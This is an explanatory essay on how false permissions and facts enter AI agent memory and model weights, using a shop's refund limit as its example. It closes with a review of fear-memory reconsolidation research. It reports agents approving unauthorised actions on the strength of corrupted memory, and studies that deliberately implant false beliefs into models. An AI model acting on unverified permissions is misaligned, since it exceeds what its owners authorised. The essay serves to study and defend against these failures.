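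When the seven memory writers read a whole history at once and produced structured records, unauthorised requests succeeded 0.8% of the time, averaged over purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. When they updated the same kind of record batch by batch, the average was 27.7%. In finance, the worst area, the memory permitted 45.4% of unauthorised requests.

Once a false permission was in the memory, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers substituted the correct record and repeated the requests, the model took the forbidden action in only 1 of 390 trials. The two acting models behaved almost identically, so a shop would gain little from replacing the model that approves refunds without also correcting the memory.

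Most of the errors in purchasing and finance came from messages that repeated an old permission after the real one had changed. In one case, an approver had allowed up to $9,500 of computing and storage from a supplier. The memory put the limit at $18,000 and added managed support. It cited three messages, none of which was an approval. Two of them reported that the old $18,000 figure had been copied into the purchasing system. The writer had filled in the record's source field, but nothing checked whether those sources could grant permission.

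The researchers tested the effect of repetition with histories that differed only in how often colleagues or status messages restated the old permission. The memory wrongly permitted 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. Writers also misread the agent's own log. In one run, the agent escalated an unauthorised $5,700 coffee order to a person for review, and the writer recorded this as permission to place the order. Across all the runs with logs, writers created 171 permissions supported only by the agent's own entries, compared with 4 in runs with neutral notices. The same mistake could occur with a refund agent that stores its own replies.

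Cerruti and colleagues tried two safeguards on the structured records:

- **Source filtering** keeps a permission only if every message it cites comes from someone who can grant one. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions that happened to cite a colleague as well as the approver.
- **Event-based memory** asks the writer only what has changed in each batch. A program adds the change to a permanent log and works out the current permissions. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, and legitimate ones from 93.0% to 68.6%, mainly because the writer missed changes.

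Neither safeguard helped in cybersecurity, where the usual problem was that the memory system rejected a badly formed or oversized update and kept the old permission. Every source in such a record can be genuine even though the permission has ended.

Rewriting the memory from the full history every three batches worked better. It cut unauthorised actions to 4.9% and left legitimate ones at 95.2%, although the writer had to read up to three times as much text. In one purchasing test, 48.1% of unauthorised requests succeeded when the rewrite came before the misleading messages, but only 2.5% did when it came after them. These rewrites require the original episodes, which is another reason to keep them.

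The histories are synthetic and make it unusually clear who has authority. A real shop's messages would be messier, which could make both the errors and the blocked refunds more common.

### Checking each update before it spreads

A system could also compare each new memory with the text it came from. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do this. The model compares the new text, the proposed change and the affected entries to check whether the memory keeps the important new information, whether it preserves older information that is still valid, and whether the text or the earlier memory supports everything the update adds. The researchers used scores from these checks to train a small model to write better memories.

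Two examples show the kinds of error to be prevented. One source text explained that a church's mosaics had not survived and that an abbot had later described the decoration. An older system stored that the abbot had described the mosaics as lively and covering the walls and dome, and left out that they were gone. Another system read a list of sample voice commands and recorded them as things the user had done.

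After training, 8.08% of TrustMem's updates left out something important, 0.14% corrupted a fact and 0.01% invented one. These rates apply to each update, so if corruptions occur independently, an agent that makes 1,000 updates has a 1 − 0.9986¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 75% chance of at least one corrupted fact.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged all three rates, and only errors it rated as major counted. Its instructions gave facts, dates, numbers and preferences as examples of key information but didn't mention the speaker or the speaker's certainty, so it might have accepted "the refund limit is $500" as a fair summary of "I think the refund limit went up to $500." On HaluMem, a separate benchmark, TrustMem missed 49% of the updates it should have made, so the 8% omission rate may not carry over to other conversations.

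Even a perfect check of this kind can only show that the memory matches the message, and the message may be wrong.

### A record for the refund limit

The agent could have stored the colleague's remark like this. The date and the details of the sources are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A staff member thinks the refund limit went up to $500, but nobody has confirmed it |
| Wording | "I think the refund limit went up to $500." |
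| Speaker | Staff member in the support chat, with no authority to set limits |
| Date | Said on 3 March; no start date given for the new limit |
| Evidence | For: the chat message of 3 March. Against: the refund manual, which gives $200 |
| Status | Unconfirmed; do not use to approve refunds |

The agent reads the claim first, so the doubt belongs in the claim's wording as well as in the status field. The agent can't infer the doubt from search rankings, because a doubtful record can rank as high as a certain one. In Kwon's tests, the numerical form of "probably an admin" was about as close to that of the unqualified claim as a confident paraphrase was.

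A program should copy the wording, speaker and date from the transcript. These details are kept to help expose errors, and a model that rewrites them can introduce the same kind of errors. The program should also look up who sent a message instead of relying on how the message describes its source. The forged "system of record" in Kwon's experiment was only a phrase in the text, and a program that looked up the real sender would have ignored it.

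The evidence field keeps both sides of the conflict. *H-Mem* (2026) describes a system with a similar rule. Its prompt for the consolidating model requires at least two source events for each lasting memory and requires the model to record conflicts instead of choosing a side. But if the same colleague mentions $500 again on Friday, the program should add the message to the evidence without treating it as confirmation.

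It is safer to base the status on evidence, so that only the manual or a manager can change it to "confirmed", than to replace it with a confidence score. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a model that gave confident statements an average score of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. In 60 synthetic scenarios, weighting memories by these scores helped when confident speakers tended to be right and did harm when the hedged statement was the true one. A colleague who confidently but wrongly said "the limit is $500" would get a high score.

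The agent can keep working with an unconfirmed record. If a customer asks for a $150 refund, the amount is within both limits, so the agent can apply the shop's other refund rules as usual. If the customer asks for $450, the amount is within only one limit, so the agent should open the manual, or ask a manager if the manual may be out of date. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026) also recommends that an agent fetch evidence when confidence in a memory is low. The payment software should reject an unconfirmed limit as grounds for a refund, because models in several of these experiments detected doubt but acted anyway, or ignored it altogether.

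Records with separate fields take longer to write and fill more of the context window. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) acknowledges the extra computation, although its system also answered questions about long conversations better than existing systems. As with admission checks, the extra effort makes most sense for entries that could do real damage if wrong, such as permissions and medical details.

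When the manager replies that the limit has always been $200, the program should change the status to "never true" rather than "expired" and add the reply as evidence. An agent that later reviews March's refunds can then find the message that led to a wrong $450 payment.

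## Errors trained into model weights

The manager's correction works because the refund record can be edited. Some systems also train what the agent has learned into the model's weights, so the agent no longer has to retrieve it. Suppose the shop did this while "approve refunds under $500" was still in memory. Even if the owner then corrected every entry in memory, the agent might still approve the $450 refund.

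### How text becomes weights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its weights. A developer can let all the weights change, or freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the originals. Both methods need examples, but an agent's memory is usually a page of notes. Distillation from context turns the notes into examples. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with the notes in its context, and another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers without them.

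Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, build on this method, with the brain's transfer of memories to the neocortex as their inspiration. They define consolidation by its result: the model should keep the benefit of a text once the text is gone, and keep its other abilities too. Two ratios measure this:

- Consolidation rate = (P_after − P_before) / (P_text − P_before)
- Retention rate = A_after / A_before

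P is the score on questions that the text should help with, and P_text is that score with the text in view. A is the score on whatever should stay the same. If a support agent answers 20% of refund questions correctly without the manual, 90% with it and 83% after training, then training raised the score by 63 points and the manual raised it by 70, so the consolidation rate is 63/70, or 90%.

The training has four steps:

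1. The model reads the text and writes questions for which the text would be useful.
2. It answers them with the text in view.
3. The student sees the same questions and answers without the text. Training adjusts only newly added weights, until the student's next-word probabilities and internal activations come close to the teacher's.
4. When another text arrives, the earlier additions stay frozen. The system mixes in old questions, with fresh answers from the current model, so that new training doesn't disrupt what the model learned before.

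The additions either give the network new units (the "Structural" version) or slightly adjust existing connections (the "Synaptic" version). Developers can merge either version into the model afterwards.

In the main test of repeated updates, a 14-billion-weight model learned 50 facts one after another. The Structural version reached a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. It gave the new fact in answer to 95.3% of direct questions, but answered only 49.4% of questions that required a further inference from it. After 25 later updates, accuracy on the early facts stayed above 96% with replay of old questions, but without it fell to 40.5% in the Structural version and 8.0% in the Synaptic one. Freezing the earlier weights wasn't enough to prevent this loss, because later additions change the signals that reach them.

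Training on an agent's experience gave more mixed results. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, one model did better after training than with the written experience in its context, but it kept only about 88% of its performance on other tests. The Synaptic version of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, learned the chores just as well but kept only 23%. On a customer-service benchmark, that version completed 56.3% of tasks, down from 60.3% before training.

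The main experiments don't test false or conflicting experience. Zhang, He and colleagues chose 50 facts that were compatible with each other, trained agents only on successful attempts, and describe checking experience before training as a separate problem. None of the four steps would catch an error. If the text given to the teacher wrongly says "the refund limit is $500", the teacher will answer accordingly, and the student will learn to give the same answer. The student would still get a high consolidation rate in the factual tests, because they measure agreement with the text.

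Two features of the method could even entrench an error, though this is an untested inference. The first step can turn a single uncertain remark into many varied practice questions for training. The fourth step takes its answers from the current model, so once the model has learned the $500 limit, later updates would train it on that limit again.

### What a false fact does once it is in the weights

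In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained false facts into a language model. They chose 24 false claims, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They then mixed these documents with ordinary web pages and trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

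The false facts affected more than the model's answers to direct questions. A model trained on the cake claim applied it when writing code for a smart oven, and the claim could affect estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the beliefs also persisted when challenged. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles lowered belief only slightly. Four rounds of debate with another model often left the belief unchanged, and in a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. The model could often identify these as wrong when asked to criticise them.

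A false refund limit for a shop probably belongs with the plausible claims that were easiest to implant, because the model's original training contains no information about the real limit, as it does about gravity. Signs of a reliable source may make little difference to whether the model believes the false limit. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, the models' belief hardly changed. Using varied documents had a larger effect, and made the models more likely to apply the false fact to indirect questions.

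Belief usually appeared only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, far more text than a colleague's single message. But a system that writes its own practice material can produce that many documents from one message, and the Cortex experiments taught facts from texts of 43 to 141 tokens each.

### Why this layer is the hardest to inspect

The owner of a text store can search for "$500" and read every entry that contains it, but model weights have no entries to search. An inspector can question the model, which may generate arguments for the error, or examine its internal activations for signs of the error.

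Slocum and colleagues tried the second approach with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones by their activations. In an 8-billion-weight model, these detected most of the implanted falsehoods. The probes missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training and three of five about earlier events.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different tool, which translates activations into words and counts words such as "false" and "mistaken". Models trained on one false fact still registered other false facts as false, but not the one they had learned. They had also lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. Their scores on three standard ability tests stayed within noise of the original scores,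 so an owner who ran only those tests after an update would have missed the damage.

Inspection works better with a copy of the model from before the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject, including false facts like the cake temperature, leaves signs that researchers can read by comparing the two models' activations. These signs may show what the training was about but not whether its content was true. When Slocum and colleagues asked models to name something true or something false that they had recently learned, the models mentioned the implanted subject about equally often in both cases.

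### Editing one fact

Model editing methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit seem suited to repairing one wrong limit, because they change selected weights directly so that a subject leads to a new answer. They need little data, but the change tends to be shallow. When Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert their false claims, the edits often installed only part of a claim and failed to carry over to related tasks. An edited refund agent might therefore state the $200 limit correctly and still approve a $450 refund, which is the first test for a lasting error.

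Repeated editing can also damage the model. In the Cortex comparison, ROME had the best consolidation rate of the older methods after 50 edits, at 28.5%. With ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and one fine-tuning method, 86% to 91% of answers ended in repetition or hit the length limit.

Edits also fade when the model receives further training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues made up to 10,000 edits to older models, then fine-tuned them on unrelated question-answering tasks. The largest drop with one common type of adapter was in Llama 2, where success on 1,000 edits fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. Success barely fell in some tests and rose slightly in a few. Several figures repeat across tables for experiments that should have given different results, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number. That pattern agrees with *Retention analysis of edited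 knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), in which models kept around 80% of their original knowledge through later training but less of their edited knowledge.

When an edit fades, the old answer doesn't always come back. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that originally placed an engraver's job in Paris. They edited the answer to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning, the model answered London. A faded correction to the refund limit could likewise leave the agent with $500 or with a third figure that nobody gave it. This comparison is an inference, because none of these editing experiments tested edits on an error trained in through an agent's experience.

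### Unlearning

Unlearning methods train a model to stop producing certain content. Researchers developed them mainly for private, copyrighted or dangerous material, but a model's owner could also try them on an error the model has learned.

After unlearning, a model can fail direct questions about a fact and still reason with it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models, using direct questions and six kinds of multi-step question. With one method on Qwen3-14B, accuracy on direct questions fell by 80.4% relative to the original model, but it didn't fall at all on questions that required reasoning backwards from a consequence that didn't hold. Other methods had different weak points, so no single type of question is a reliable test of whether the fact is gone.

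Further training can restore content that unlearning seemed to remove. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports one comparison on Yi-6B, a 2023 model, in which special prompts, jailbreaks and lower numerical precision recovered almost nothing, but retraining brought the score back to within 0.69 points of the original. A model can therefore pass every test its owner runs in conversation and still regain the error at the next update.

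The evidence is less clear on how closely later training must resemble the old content to restore it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found full recovery after fine-tuning on a few related examples and none after fine-tuning on unrelated ones. *BLUR* (2025) found some recovery even with harmless general data, and more when the data overlapped with what the model had unlearned. A support agent's next training run would presumably include more refund conversations, so the risk of restoring the old content would be relatively high.

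*BLADE* (2026) comes closest to testing a trained-in falsehood, because it uses invented facts about fictional people. Both the new method and the competing method did worse when researchers retrained the model on the forgotten facts. A shop could accidentally retrain its model in the same way if it removed the $500 rule from the weights but left it in the text store that supplies the next update.

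Newer methods reduce the problem. At equal levels of forgetting, an addition described in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) let less of the content return. But *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B models treated with two methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after retraining, and that some of the models that seemed to resist had lost their general abilities. Selective suppression can also affect related knowledge. In the Cortex experiments, training models to refuse questions about particular people or things lowered scores on neighbouring knowledge by roughly 9 to 20 points.

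For the refund agent, unlearning is also only half a repair. It might remove $500, but somebody would still have to supply $200.

### Choosing a repair

The remaining options undo the training instead of adding more. The table lists what each repair depends on. The entries on discarding an adapter and restoring a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) are inferences from how these systems work, because none of the experiments above compared all five repairs on the same error.

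| Repair | What the owner must have kept | What it can damage or leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the adapter | The adapter as a separate file, and a list of the episodes behind it | Loses everything else the adapter taught; later adapters may depend on it or have rehearsed its error |
| Restore a checkpoint | A copy from before the error, and the date the error entered training | Loses every later update, including good ones |
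| Retrain without the source | A clean checkpoint, the remaining training data, and provenance for anything derived from the source | Costs the most computing; the error returns if a derived entry stays in the data |
| Edit the fact | The correct answer and access to the weights | May not reach consequences, can harm general ability, and may fade |
| Unlearn the content | Examples of what to remove and of what to preserve | May leave indirect routes to the fact, harm nearby knowledge, and fail after retraining |

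Unlearning tries to match the result of retraining the model without the source. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines success as behaving like a model that never saw the unwanted data, and notes that harmless later training should not revive the data in such a model. For an agent, the source has to include the colleague's message and everything derived from it, including any practice questions generated for training.

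Discarding an adapter would be quicker, but it may not remove the error cleanly. Cortex trains each adapter while the earlier ones are active and uses replay to preserve their answers. Removing the third of fifty could therefore disturb the 47 that follow it, or leave some of the $500 rule in them. The main Cortex experiments don't include removing an adapter. Until somebody tests this, it is safer to go back to the checkpoint before the bad update and repeat the later updates from clean records.

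### What to train in, and when

The evidence supports keeping a memory as text until it has passed real checks, because an error in text is easier to find and fixing it doesn't put the model's other abilities at risk. No experiment here compared waiting a week with waiting six months before training a memory into weights. *Position* (2026) argues on design grounds for infrequent updates that draw on a long-term store, but it gives no tested interval.

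How long a rule has been in the memory store is a poor measure of how well it has been checked, since a false rule that nobody uses for six months has not been tested. A better measure is the number of uses that could have exposed an error. If each such use had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the error would have a 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% chance of going unnoticed through 30 uses. But each use of the refund rule may have almost no chance of exposing the error, because a wrong payment looks like a success until an audit. The owner should compare the rule with the manual before training, however often the agent has used it.

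Some memories probably don't belong in weights. A company can change its refund limit with a memo, and the agent can easily look up the current limit. The procedure for operating the payment software changes less often and has many small steps, so training is more useful there, provided that the agent does no worse on tests of its other work.

Keeping updates separable takes little storage. Each Structural addition in the 50-fact test had 0.74 million weights. At two bytes per weight, all 50 would take up about 74 megabytes, compared with 28 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. An owner can merge them for everyday use and still keep the separate files, the original checkpoint and a list of the episodes behind each update. It also makes sense to train refund rules and software skills separately, so that removing a bad rule doesn't remove a good skill. This requires more training runs, and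 the replay results suggest that each new run needs to rehearse material from the earlier ones, with answers checked against the current text records instead of taken from the model.

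## What recall does to a memory in animals and people

A brain holds its memories in the strength of connections between cells, much as a trained model holds what it has learned in its weights, so nobody can look up one wrong fact and replace it as they could in a text store. In animals, though, recalling a memory can make it changeable for a few hours before it becomes stable again, a process neuroscientists call reconsolidation. This suggests that a memory system could correct an error when it recalls the memory containing it, without searching for the error first.

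The "consolidation" in "reconsolidation" refers to the process that happens in individual connections between neurons soon after learning, not to the much slower systems consolidation.

### Fear that faded only after recall

The idea dates from 1968, when Misanin, Miller and Lewis taught animals to fear a signal and gave them a convulsive electric shock to the brain a day later. The treatment left the fear intact. But animals that briefly met the signal again just before the treatment lost their fear. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux revived the idea in 2000 with a more selective method:

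1. They trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a foot shock.
2. At least a day later, they played the tone without the shock, as a reminder.
3. Shortly afterwards, they injected anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, into the amygdala.
4. They later played the tone again and measured how much the rats froze.

Kindt (2018) summarises the results in *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory*. Four hours after the reminder and the injection, the rats were as afraid as before, but after 24 hours they froze much less. Rats kept their fear if they received the injection six hours after the reminder or without any reminder.

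These comparisons rule out some simpler explanations. If anisomycin had damaged the amygdala, it should have reduced the fear without a reminder too. If it had only stopped the rats from freezing, the effect should have appeared at four hours. Nader and colleagues concluded that recall had made the memory unstable, and that the cells needed new proteins to store it again.

However, the rats may still have had the memory but been unable to retrieve it. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which anisomycin after recall weakened a learned response the next day, but the response was back after six days. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) notes that in some animal experiments a second dose of the drug before the test brought the memory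 back. Perhaps those animals had come to associate the memory with the drugged state and needed that state to recall it. This matters for someone trying to remove an error, because an error that is only blocked can return.

### What opens the window and what closes it

A recalled memory probably stays open to change for no more than about six hours, according to Noël (2023) in *A critical perspective on updating drug memories*. This period ends when the cells have restabilised the connections, which requires them to switch on genes and build new proteins. Anisomycin interferes with this process, which is why the drug takes time to show an effect and has none once the connections are stable again.

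Before a recalled memory can be changed, it must go through a separate step called destabilisation, in which cells break down some of the proteins at existing connections. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* (Vaverková, Milton and Merlo, 2020) reviews drugs that act on this step alone. Blocking one type of receptor in the amygdala prevents a fear memory from destabilising. Blocking another type stops animals from expressing the memory but does not prevent it from destabilising. Whether an animal acts on a memory is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the memory has destabilised.

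The effect is also specific to what the animal recalls. In one experiment that Gershman's team discusses, rats had learned to fear two signals, each paired separately with a shock. A drug given after a reminder of one signal reduced the rats' fear of that signal but not of the other. When rats had learned the two signals together, a reminder of either one made both memories open to change. Correcting one memory through recall may therefore leave a closely related one unchanged.

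### Too little surprise, enough and too much

Recall alone does not open a memory. What happens depends on the prediction error, or how much the experience surprises the animal. Vaverková and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, which researchers tell apart by giving a drug that blocks memory storage straight after the reminder:

| Experience at recall | Outcome | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
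| What the animal expected | Recall only | None |
| A moderate surprise | Reconsolidation | Weakens the old memory |
| Somewhat more surprise | "Limbo" | None |
| A long or often repeated surprise | Extinction, in which a competing memory forms | Weakens the new memory, so the old response stays |

For an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a tone, one tone without a shock is usually about the right amount of surprise to make the memory changeable. But how surprising a reminder is depends on the earlier training. In one set of human experiments, when a picture had always come with a shock during training, a reminder that also ended in a shock did not make the memory changeable. The same reminder did make it changeable when only one picture in three had come with a shock.

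In limbo, one of the four outcomes, the old memory is closed to change again and no new one has begun to form. The best-known human evidence for it comes from Sevenster and colleagues in Kindt's laboratory. Their participants saw a picture that came with a shock every second time it appeared. The next day, they should have expected no shock on the first showing and a shock on the second.

One group saw the picture once without a shock, which did not surprise them. A second group saw it twice, which surprised them once, and a third saw it four times. Participants then took propranolol, a blood-pressure drug that seems to interfere with reconsolidation. A day later, fear had dropped sharply only in the group that saw the picture twice. The four showings had not reduced fear on their own either, so the researchers concluded that those participants were in limbo.

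The same laboratory later failed to repeat this result. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, tested 91 people and found no evidence that propranolol had worked after a single surprise. The other two groups should have kept their fear, but they also reacted no more strongly to the shock picture than to a safe one. Without a lasting fear response for comparison, the researchers couldn't tell whether the drug had failed.

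The researchers had replaced the original pictures of a spider and a gun with abstract patterns, and had told participants that the shock came every second time. Either change might matter. But if a laboratory that specialises in finding the window can miss it that easily, nobody can yet say how much surprise is needed to open it for a given person's memory.

### How an extinguished fear returns

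Extinction is better understood. If the tone sounds many times without a shock, the animal gradually stops freezing. It is tempting to conclude that it has unlearned the fear, but the fear can come back in several ways:

- **Spontaneous recovery:** the fear returns after time has passed.
- **Renewal:** it returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened.
- **Reinstatement:** it returns after a few shocks without the tone.

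None of these experiences teaches the animal that the tone predicts a shock, so the old association must have survived. The standard explanation is that extinction creates a second memory, in which the tone is harmless, and that this memory competes with the first. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, the safety memory at first suppressed the rats' fear but later failed to. The researchers expected short reminder sessions on days 7, 14 and 21 to keep the safety memory strong, and the rats that had them were protected against the return of fear.

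Extinction may change the original fear memory a little while mostly building a new one. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that fear usually returns only in part after extinction, and that extinction seems to weaken some of the connections behind the original memory.

### Old cause or new cause?

Gershman and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the uneven effects of surprise. In their model, an animal treats each experience as the product of a hidden state of the world, called a latent cause. One cause might produce tones followed by shocks, and another harmless tones. When a tone sounds and no shock follows, the animal has to infer whether the old cause is still active or a new one has replaced it. The animal revises the old memory more when the old cause is more probable. If a new cause is much more probable, the animal forms a new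 memory and leaves the old one nearly unchanged.

For a single signal, the calculation has four parts:

- **Prior for an old cause k:** pₖ = Σ 1/(time since each earlier experience assigned to k). Recent and frequent causes get a higher value.
- **Prior for a new cause:** a constant, α.
- **Fit:** fₖ = exp(−(r − wₖ)² / 2σ²), where r is the shock observed, wₖ is the shock expected under cause k, and σ² is how much the animal thinks shocks vary.
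- **Probability of each cause:** qₖ = pₖfₖ / Σ pⱼfⱼ, where the sum covers every cause, including the new one.

The animal then updates its expectation, with a learning rate η:

wₖ ← wₖ + η qₖ (r − wₖ)

This is the running average from the discussion of slow learning, except that the learning rate shrinks when the observation probably belongs to something else.

This example uses the researchers' settings of α = 0.1, σ² = 0.4 and η = 0.3, and counts a day as 20 units of time. Suppose a rat had three pairings of tone and shock, one unit apart, and now expects a shock of 0.8 on a scale where the actual shock is 1. A day after the last pairing, the tone sounds without a shock, so r = 0.

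- Old cause: the prior is 1/20 + 1/21 + 1/22 ≈ 0.143 and the fit is exp(−0.64/0.8) ≈ 0.449. Their product is about 0.064.
- New cause: the prior is 0.1. The fit is 1, assuming that a new cause starts with no expectation of a shock. The product is 0.1.
- The probability of the old cause is 0.064/0.164 ≈ 0.39.
- The new expectation is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.39 × 0.8 ≈ 0.71.

The rat finds it somewhat more likely that something new is going on, but still weakens its old memory a little. (The example leaves out how well each cause predicts the tone itself, which matters little when the tone hasn't changed.)

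Changing one number at a time shows why a moderate surprise does the most:

| Shock expected | Time since training | Probability of the old cause | Drop in the old expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | One day | 58% | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | One day | 39% | 0.094 |
| 2.0 | One day | 1% | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | One month | 6% | 0.015 |

When no shock comes, a rat that barely expected one has little to correct. A rat that expected a very strong shock attributes its absence to a new cause, and the old memory survives almost intact. The same happens when the training was long ago, because a cause from that time is less likely to be active now.

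The model also explains spontaneous recovery. Suppose extinction took place a day after training. One day after extinction, an extinction trial is 20 units old and a training trial is 40, so the extinction trial counts twice as much. A month after extinction, the ages are 200 and 220 units, so the extinction trial counts only 10% more. The two memories now have almost equal weight, and some of the fear returns. The model implies that recovery is never complete, which a few experiments seem to contradict.

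Gershman's team chose the model's settings by hand and aimed to match the direction of results, not their size. The model has no separate unstable stage, only a gradual shift from one cause to another. Its main contribution is to treat the choice between revising a memory and starting a new one as an inference, which an animal can get wrong. A rat that wrongly infers a new cause keeps its false memory, because it assigns any later evidence against that memory to the new cause.

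### Old and strong memories

Boundary conditions are the circumstances in which recall does not make a memory open to change. The two most often reported are the memory's age and strength. Milekic and Alberini (2002) found that blocking protein synthesis with a drug after recall disrupted recent memories in rats but not those about two weeks old or older. Nader's team had disrupted a 14-day-old fear memory, so two weeks cannot be a universal limit. Suzuki and colleagues later found that extra training also protected a fear memory, which persisted despite a reminder and the drug.

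Other experiments suggest that resistant memories only need a different reminder. For example, a strongly trained fear of a place became open to change after ten minutes in that place, while three minutes was enough for an ordinary fear. Longer sessions also made older memories open to change, and rats' memories of cocaine cues could still be changed after many weeks. But a longer reminder doesn't always work. The same session that made a strong memory of a reward open to change led to extinction when the memory was weakly trained.

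Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Destabilizing Different Strengths of Fear Memories Requires Different Degrees of Prediction Error*, tried to adjust the amount of surprise in people. During training, a picture always came with two shocks. For some participants the shocks came at unpredictable moments, which was meant to create a stronger fear. The next day, the researchers showed the picture with only one shock and began extinction ten minutes later. This procedure kept the ordinary fear from returning, but not the stronger one. Showing the picture twice, with one shock each time, did keep the stronger fear from returning. The groups had only 16 to 19 people each, and the method of giving a reminder before extinction is disputed.

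Vaverková and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem with boundary conditions. If a drug works after a reminder, researchers infer that the memory opened, but if it doesn't, they can say that the reminder did not meet the boundary conditions, so no result could count against the theory. A direct sign of destabilisation in the brain would solve this, but nobody has one that works in real time. Kindt's group found a partial substitute in people by asking them how strongly they expected a shock. Only reminders that later changed this expectation opened the memory. These ratings at least measure surprise separately from the drug's effect.

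### The dispute over human fear

Anisomycin is too toxic to give to people, so human studies use propranolol or no drug. In a series of experiments by Kindt's group, one propranolol pill taken around the time of a reminder removed people's exaggerated startle at a picture that had been paired with shocks. The startle did not return a day or a month later, but the participants still remembered and expected the shocks. Because the treatment changed an emotional reaction and not the factual memory, it is a doubtful model for correcting a false belief.

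Later results with propranolol conflict. Deng, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear*, reported that the drug kept fear from returning when a reminder of the shock itself was used to reactivate the memory. Chalkia and Weermeijer's team found only a temporary effect.

The drug-free method was more promising because it seemed to rewrite a memory with new information. In 2009, Monfils and colleagues gave rats one reminder of a feared tone, waited between ten minutes and an hour, and then began extinction. The fear did not come back. They proposed that the reminder had made the fear memory open to change, so that extinction rewrote it instead of creating a competing memory.

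*Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (Schiller, Monfils and colleagues, 2010) reported the same effect in people. On the first day, participants saw coloured squares, one of which sometimes came with a mild shock. On the second day, everyone had extinction training. One group had a reminder ten minutes beforehand, another had one six hours beforehand, and the rest had none. On the third day, fear returned in every group except the ten-minute group, which still seemed protected a year later.

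Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the main comparison after a journal had agreed to publish the outcome. They recruited 246 people and analysed data from 124, about three times as many as in the same two groups of the original study. They measured fear by how much more participants sweated at the shock square than at the safe one. Between the end of extinction and the next day, this difference rose from 0.01 to 0.22 in the group with a reminder and from 0.01 to 0.17 in the group without. Fear returned in both groups, and the reminder had no reliable effect.

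The attempt also exposed problems in the original study. Both teams excluded participants who had not clearly learned the fear and then lost it. The rules that Schiller's team had published would have excluded about three quarters of the replication's first 35 participants, but the original paper reported excluding only 8%. McIntosh and Chambers (2020), in *The three R's of scientific integrity*, an editorial in the journal that published the replication, report that Schiller acknowledged the team had left out many more people, around half of those enrolled, on "a judgment call" after seeing early data. They add that the original team shared its data and published a correction.

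Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) then reanalysed those data four ways, using the published exclusion rules, the corrected rules, no exclusions, and the original hand-made selection. Only the hand-made selection gave results resembling the paper's conclusions, and even then one critical comparison was not statistically significant. The editorial concludes that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect, but it does not judge other studies.

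Those other studies had mixed results. A 2016 meta-analysis found a small to moderate benefit in people and no significant benefit for fear in animals. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, which is more recent, found that only a minority of later studies reproduced Schiller's finding.

Even where a reminder does help, reconsolidation may not be the reason. In *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear*, Cahill, Wood and colleagues (2018) gave some rats a reminder that ended in the expected shock, which should not have destabilised the memory. After extinction, these rats were as slow to relearn the fear as rats that had a surprising reminder. The reminder may have made extinction work better without destabilising the memory. In *Retrieval-Extinction and Relapse Prevention*,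 Kuijer, Ferragud and Milton (2020) cite similar evidence from rats that sought alcohol, where extinction before the reminder also helped. But they describe an experiment with a food signal in which blocking destabilisation removed the benefit, so the question is still open.

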